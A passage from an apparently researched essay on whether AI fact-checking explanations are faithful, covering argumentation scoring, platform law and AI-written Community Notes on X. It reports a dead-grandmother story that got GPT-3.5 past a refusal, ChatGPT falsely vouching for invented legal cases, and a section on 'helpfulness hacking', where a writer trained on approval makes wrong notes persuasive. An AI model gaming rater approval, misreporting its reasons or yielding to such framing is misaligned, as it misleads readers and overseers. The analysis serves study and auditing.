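When the arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy was five to eight percentage points below ordinary prompting, a range that covers both the shallow and the deeper version. When the model's own confidence served as the starting score, the system did about as well as direct questioning, but that confidence was almost as accurate without any arguments. In a pilot, adding arguments to the confidence score had raised accuracy from 65% to 67.5%, but the researchers chose their prompts because they did best in that pilot, which tends to exaggerate a gain.

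The starting score matters for faithfulness because the explanation gives no reason for it. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument has a strength of 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. From a neutral start, the same two arguments would have produced a score of 0.575. If a claim starts at 0.9, the attack must exceed the support by more than 0.44 to change the verdict. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a related system, warns that extreme starting scores can leave the final result insensitive to the arguments.

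A publisher can therefore start from 0.5 and base the result on the arguments, which loses some accuracy, or recover that accuracy by relying on a number that nobody has explained.

Later tests do not remove this conflict. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tried Freedman and colleagues' method on six collections of debates, where the task was to judge outcomes such as which side had won. The method was right about 65% of the time, against 74% when they asked the model directly. Their own version, which bases the arguments on what the speakers said and takes the starting score from a second model, was right 78% of the time. Its accuracy fell when they used a neutral starting score instead.

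For fact-checking, Han and colleagues treat each piece of retrieved evidence as an argument. A model marks which pieces contradict each other, and credibility scores determine which of them prevails. A version that used the outcome to filter the evidence scored 80.5% on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, and it beat an ordinary model with the same evidence in every setting they report. But in this version a language model gives the verdict after reading the filtered evidence, so the argument is no longer guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of how the verdict was reached.

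Training may reduce the drawbacks of producing faithful explanations. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains both the model that scores the arguments and the model that writes them, using the formula's results as feedback, and it adds "uncertain" as a possible verdict. The formula would still compute the verdict from the explanation. However, such training could favour whatever scores lead to correct verdicts, so a score of 0.8 might no longer reflect how good the argument is.

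### How deep a faithful explanation must go

The formula guarantees only that the explanation is faithful about how the scores produce the verdict. It does not show why the model chose these arguments over others, or why it gave one of them a score of 0.8. Suppose Reed claims that the mayor broke her promise, and the model's input includes his name. The model gives the attacking argument 0.8 because Reed made the claim, and would have given it 0.5 if another councillor had. The supporting argument scores 0.6 either way. By the earlier calculation, the system rates the claim false when Reed makes it and true when another councillor does.

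Reed would see the same two arguments that his colleague would have seen, with a different score beside one of them. The explanation would accurately describe how the scores produced the verdict but omit the name that decided it. Faithfulness at the level of arguments is therefore not enough to satisfy the faithfulness view.

Asking the model why it chose 0.8 would only produce another self-report. *ARGORA* calculates the score as the average of three others, for relevance, supporting evidence and logic. *ART* (2026) has a judge model decide which of two opposing arguments is stronger. Readers learn a little more from either method, but the model's reasons for these judgements remain hidden. Those reasons matter because the verdict depends directly on the scores, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

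Such scores also don't show how the model would have decided without the formula. Freedman and Toni also had their models score each attribute separately, much as an argumentative system scores arguments. The highest-scoring attribute matched the most influential one in their fitted formula only 61% of the time, no better than when the models named an attribute directly. A publisher can use scored arguments to explain a verdict that the scores produced, but can't present them as a faithful explanation of a verdict that the same model reached by ordinary prompting.

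How much of this matters depends on what people need the explanation for. The publisher can honestly print "Rated false because the argument against the claim scored higher", and Reed can dispute the argument or its score. But nobody could use that explanation to predict how the system will treat his next claim, or to discover that it treats him differently from his colleagues. For that, they need to know that his name influenced the rating, but not which parts of the neural network carried the influence. Asking a publisher to disclose influences that people could object to is more modest than demanding the whole computation, which would be the unicorn that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. A publisher can at least test for the influences it suspects.

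This is easier when a system produces arguments and scores them in separate steps. In Freedman and colleagues' design, the scoring prompt contains only an argument and the statement it supports or attacks, so Reed's name can affect the score only if it appears in one of them. The publisher can remove the name before scoring, or repeat the scoring with other names and report the result beneath the arguments: "In 50 runs with other councillors' names, the scores stayed the same." An auditor with access to the system could repeat those runs.

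## What the public can trust under each standard

An auditor can rerun a system with other councillors' names, but most people see only a verdict and a few sentences beneath it. They may have to decide from these whether to believe the verdict, rely on the system for other claims, or trust the organisation that publishes it. An explanation can justify one of these kinds of trust without justifying the others.

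### Trust in a verdict, a system and a publisher

A sound argument can justify belief in a single verdict without any trust in the software. Someone who checks the official unemployment figures has a good reason to reject Reed's claim, even if she thinks System B is worthless. She still has to trust the statistics office, and she has to trust whoever looked for contrary evidence unless she looks for it herself.

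She learns little from her check about the system's next verdict. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from outside fact-checking. GPT-3.5 refused to describe how to make a dangerous substance and explained its refusal by citing the words in the request that named the substance. A user might conclude that the model refuses every request containing those words. But the model answered the same request when it was placed inside a story about a dead grandmother. A faithful account of the first refusal would have helped the user predict this, much as disclosing that System B relies on Reed's name would help readers predict its mistakes.

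Neither kind of explanation shows whether the publisher chose fairly which claims to check. Suppose Reed and another councillor, Hall, each make 20 false claims in a year, and the publisher checks all of Reed's but only five of Hall's. Every verdict is right and every explanation is both sound and faithful, yet readers will think that Reed makes four times as many false claims as Hall. To notice the problem, they would need to know which claims the publisher did not check.

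### Stated trust and deserved trust

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust something. The answers may have little to do with how much trust it deserves, which depends on how reliable it is.

Disclosing the use of AI usually lowers stated trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after they disclosed it. People who viewed AI favourably lost less trust. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and disclosure lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people rated identical news articles more favourably when told that a human had written them.

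Whether such a fall in trust is good depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose that learning about the software lowers readers' confidence in a verdict from 85% to 70%. Their confidence is now further from the system's actual accuracy if it is right 90% of the time, but closer if it is right only 60% of the time.

People can also lose trust in a publisher without losing trust in its text. *LLM or Human?* cites an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change people's trust in the quality of the writing but made its creator seem less qualified. A publisher that asks readers only "Do you trust this?" would not know whether they were judging the text or its creator.

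The amount of disclosure matters too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, one line about it, or a detailed account. Only the detailed account lowered their scores on a trust questionnaire and their willingness to subscribe. But people checked sources more often with either disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. For a fact-checker that wants readers to verify its verdicts, the extra checking might be worth some loss of stated trust. The sample was small, though, and interviews suggested that people checked sources mainly because the topic interested them.

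These experiments did not test fact-checks. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, in which participants found a fact-checking system more useful when it gave explanations, even though the explanations did not consistently improve their judgements. Adding explanations could therefore raise a publisher's trust ratings without making the publisher more trustworthy.

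### A standard for each use

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on what people use an explanation for. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, with an explanation that lists white blood cell counts and serotonin levels as the basis. This reassures the doctor, but the model actually used the number of days since the patient's last visit. The doctor needs a faithful explanation. But a student who asks for the value of 5! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5) will learn more from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model actually memorised the answer.

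Agarwal and colleagues say that a student needs a plausible explanation, but she needs a sound one, because a convincing calculation with a mistake in it would not help her. They also assign standards to whole fields, requiring faithfulness in healthcare, finance and law, and giving priority to plausibility in education and storytelling. Fact-checking is hard to classify this way because the same verdict can appear in a classroom, a newsroom and a court, so it is more useful to ask what each person intends to do with the verdict.

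A casual reader who wants to know about unemployment needs a short, sound argument with a link to the figures. Since she probably won't open the link, she also needs some assurance that somebody has checked the argument. A description of what caused the system's verdict would mostly waste her time, unless it showed that the system is unreliable on claims of this kind.

A professional fact-checker will open the links. She also needs a true account of the search, so that she can repeat it and see what the system missed. Once she has confirmed a verdict herself, it matters little what led the software to it. But if she uses the tool every day, she needs to know which influences cause its errors, because its verdicts will partly determine which claims she examines more closely.

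An auditor can't assume that either kind of explanation is accurate, because the audit is meant to test that. The auditor needs access to the system, the records of past checks and the claims that the publisher decided not to check. A faithful explanation is still useful because it can suggest what to test. If the explanation lists the speaker's name as an influence on one verdict, the auditor knows to vary the name in the next hundred checks.

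Someone whose post a platform restricts because of a verdict has the strongest claim to a faithful explanation. She needs the evidence to dispute the verdict, and she needs to know what the platform relied on in order to dispute its decision.

### What the law requires when a platform restricts a post

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, a service that hosts users' content must send a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty covers removing a post, making it less visible, cutting off payments and suspending an account. The statement must give the facts and circumstances the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground for the decision, any use of automated means in making it, and the ways to challenge it.

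The duty therefore covers restrictions that follow from automated verdicts, but not the verdicts themselves. If a platform labels Reed's post "refuted" and does nothing else, Article 17 probably gives him no right to a statement. If it also demotes the post for breaking its rules on misinformation, he should receive one.

The words "relied on" bring the law close to the faithfulness view. If the platform demoted the post only because System B had refuted it, citing the unemployment figures as its reason would misreport the decision. But the platform could truthfully write that it had relied on an automated verdict from an outside fact-checker. Reed would then know that the verdict counted against him, but not that his name had caused it. He could argue for more detail, since the Act also requires the statement to be precise enough for him to use his remedies effectively. However, Article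 17 does not expressly require an account of how a model reached its output.

The platform might also ask the model what would have changed its verdict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, in *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models could edit an input in a way that would change their answer. The edits usually changed the answer, but a useful edit must also change no more than necessary, and the paper's subtitle calls such explanations unreliable. Suppose System B tells Reed that it would have supported his claim if another councillor had made it and the rate had fallen to 4.0%. That may be true, but it doesn't tell him which of the two changes mattered. The platform could find out by testing the name and the figures separately.

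### Sarkar's proposal to relabel explanations

One response to these problems is to stop presenting what models write about themselves as explanations. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, he argues that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation together does not change this, although the two may be more consistent with each other.

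Sarkar's main example of the danger is the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT to verify the cases, it answered that they were real and appeared in legal databases. Sarkar thinks such false confidence discourages critical thinking, and that people will lose trust in AI systems when they discover that the explanations were not what they seemed.

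He proposes that a model asked for an explanation should reply, "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, while stating that they do not explain how it reached that answer. Users would treat the arguments as an aid to their own thinking.

This would largely solve the honesty problem with "because", since the publisher would no longer claim to report a cause. It also suits people who mainly want help with a decision. Sarkar points out that someone who asks software for a spreadsheet formula needs to understand the formula, not the model that wrote it.

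But a labeled argument can still be unsound, and readers who know that it does not describe the system can still believe its false statements. Sarkar supports his proposal with research on related measures, such as guiding questions that help people understand what they read, but he does not test the disclaimer itself. Presenting arguments on both sides could also make a settled question look open. For Reed's claim, a publisher might do better to print the argument from the official figures, label it as an argument, and add a question such as "Did the office change its definition of unemployment between 2015 and 2020?"

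The disclaimer would also be wrong for some systems. It suits models that are simply asked for their reasons. *Mind the Gap* tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a gap between their self-explanations and their actual reasoning. But in Freedman and colleagues' design, a formula computes the verdict from the arguments, so the arguments partly explain it. Sarkar himself accepts links to web sources as "true explanations" because they rest on an authority outside the model. By the definitions used here, links make an answer verifiable but need not show what led the model to it.

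If System B adds Sarkar's disclaimer to its paragraph of official figures, the paragraph no longer misleads Reed about the system's reasons, but he still doesn't know what they are.

### Publishing a process record

A publisher could instead print a record of the fact-checking process beside the argument. For the supplement claim, this record would show the nine trials that the explanation left out.

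Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that writes corrections for posts on X and could produce much of this kind of record. One model, Grok-4-fast, searches the web and X for evidence. Another, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the post needs a correction and writes it. Li and Bakker separated these steps so that people could audit how the system collects, selects and uses evidence. The system wrote no correction for about 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for about another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. A full process record would also include these decisions not to write a correction.

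Ordinary program code should record each step as it happens, so that the record can confirm that a search took place. If a language model writes the record afterwards, it is another self-report and could contain the invented methodology that one fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues feared.

The record would not show how much weight the system gave to what it found, so a publisher would still have to add the result of a test with other names. A long record helps only those who read it, so it will be more useful to fact-checkers and auditors than to casual readers. If the result of the experiment on detailed disclosure also holds for fact-checks, people may say they trust a publisher less when it prints the full record, even if it deserves more trust than a competitor that prints nothing.

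### How AI-written Community Notes work

Community Notes, the correction system on X, is a public test of many of these ideas. Since 2021, volunteers have written notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers have rated the notes. A note can have up to 280 characters, and each link counts as one character, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025). That leaves room for a brief argument and its sources, but not for a record of how the writer reached the conclusion.

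X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and so are reporting on their own product, describe the procedure in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Anyone with a suitable account can run an AI writer, which receives lists of posts that users have questioned. X first examines the writer's 50 most recent test notes. At least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough must score well with a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. At least 95% must also have working links, but this test does not check whether the linked pages support the notes.

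After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of notes that reached "helpful" status minus the number that reached "not helpful" status, divided by all its recent notes, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

Raters mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "incorrect". An algorithm then looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its central formula, which predicts a rating *r* as

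*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The note's helpfulness score is *i*ₙ.

In a simple example, two raters have opposite viewpoints, +1 and −1, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for both. If one rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the formula gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.2. If both rate it 1, its viewpoint is 0 and its score is 0.7. The algorithm thus attributes one-sided support to the note's viewpoint, so that support adds little to the helpfulness score. In practice, the algorithm uses many ratings and lowers the scores of notes that have few. A note appears under the post for everyone only if its score is high enough.

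### The growth of AI-written notes

In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news outlet Indicator. Miller and colleagues report that SpaceXAI's Community Writer alone produced 52% in June, and that the daily number of notes shown, by humans and AI together, grew by 86.0% in about a year.

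Raters seem to like AI-written notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of the seven months to March 2026, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. AI and human writers choose different posts, so that comparison is not entirely fair. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes by their system with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI notes had often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 against 0.18. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on one post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

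X tells raters which notes are AI-written, and these notes still did well, even though disclosure reduced trust in experiments. Without an unlabelled version for comparison, there is no way to know whether they would have done better without the label.

X has also tried a closer collaboration, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of such notes. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Revision made the notes more helpful, especially after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. They still reached the public less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, partly because too few people took part. For someone like Reed, this form of note has an advantage over a fixed explanation, because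 people who see a mistake can get the text changed.

### Whether raters judge soundness or plausibility

Li, De and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. A rating records how a person responds to a note, so it directly measures the note's plausibility. Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree makes the test stricter, because a note can't pass by appealing to only one side. But both sides can believe the same false statement, so approval is evidence of soundness only to the extent that raters check the argument.

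Raters do catch some errors. CJR found AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term, and raters kept them from appearing. A study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues and published before X admitted AI writers, found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. De and colleagues found that notes improved most after someone challenged their main claim, which also suggests that raters respond to substance.

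The reasons that raters tick give a more detailed picture. Li and Bakker compared them for AI and human notes on the same posts:

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

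The top two rows show shares of favourable or mixed ratings, and the others show shares of unfavourable or mixed ones. AI notes did better on sources and tone, but the small difference on "incorrect" was not statistically significant. The two kinds of note may have been equally accurate, or raters may find errors hard to see in both. The better marks for sources were partly deserved, since the AI notes cited outlets with higher independent ratings for factual reporting, though even a reputable source may not support the sentence that cites it.

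Other studies suggest that raters often miss such failures. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used an automated framework to check notes on health, and it judged 14.0% of the notes that raters had found helpful to be incorrect. Some of those notes misread their sources or drew conclusions that the sources did not support. The framework will have made mistakes too, but the paper concludes that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), when a claim was harder to check, raters were slightly more likely to say that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call the note incorrect or its sources unreliable. The complaints about missing points are encouraging, because omissions seem to be what readers of a single explanation are least likely to notice.

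Raters also use their own views of which sources are reliable. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful. Raters praised notes with these links more often for good sources, but also complained more often that the sources were unreliable.

### Writing for the raters' approval

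The weakness of ratings matters more when a writer learns from them. The Community Writer includes a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained on what people had found helpful. The system drafts up to three notes with each of two models and keeps each model's best draft, as scored by the helpfulness predictor that X applies to new writers. Another model rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

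Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking". If notes can win approval without being accurate, a model trained to maximize approval may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong.

Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, 90 sound and ten unsound, and raters approve 20% of the sound notes and 5% of the unsound ones. On average, 18.5 notes appear, and 97% of those are sound. If the writer then learns to make its unsound notes as appealing as its sound ones, raters approve 20% of both. Twenty notes appear, but only 90% are sound, the same share as among the notes submitted, so the raters' approval no longer favours sound notes. The approval rate has still risen from 18.5% to 20%, which would look like an improvement and could earn the writer a larger quota.

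No evidence shows that this has happened on X, and the Community Writer has some protection against it. One component compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited pages, and rejects a note if the source doesn't show what the note needs it to. But Miller and colleagues judge their system by approval, views, speed and the number of ratings it uses, not by an independent check of accuracy, so their results could not reveal the problem. Li, De and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system attack a note while another defends it. A more direct test would be to give professional fact-checkers a random sample of the AI notes shown to the public and have them search independently for evidence that the notes left out.

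Even a reliable rating system controls only which notes X displays. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note claiming that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was recent, and raters never approved the note. According to CJR, screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

### Which posts get a note

Raters have some say over whether a post should have a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at notes on posts that users had asked someone to verify. When a note called the post misleading and a rater found the note unhelpful, the rater's reason was "note not needed" 54.3% of the time and "incorrect" 29.4% of the time. R Street found the same main complaint about AI notes, which sometimes corrected jokes. But raters can object only to notes that someone has written, and they can't see the similar posts that an AI writer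 passed over.

X's rules and the writers' designs affect which posts get checked. R Street found that AI writers could submit notes only on posts they classed as misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes were on posts the note writers considered accurate. The Community Writer also uses a model to predict which posts will end up with an approved note, and discards most of the posts on the largest list. The model's inputs include the poster's follower count and how raters received earlier notes on their posts. This filtering is practical because volunteers have limited time, but a politician's record can influence whether the system checks their next post, even if it doesn't affect what the note says.

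This is the same problem as with Reed and Hall, and no note would reveal it. SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code, so anyone can see that it uses the author's history as an input. To find out how much that history matters, an auditor would need to compare the posts the system chose with the ones it discarded. X gives the largest list of posts only to AI writers whose helpful notes have outnumbered their unhelpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days, so an outside auditor would first have to run a successful AI writer.
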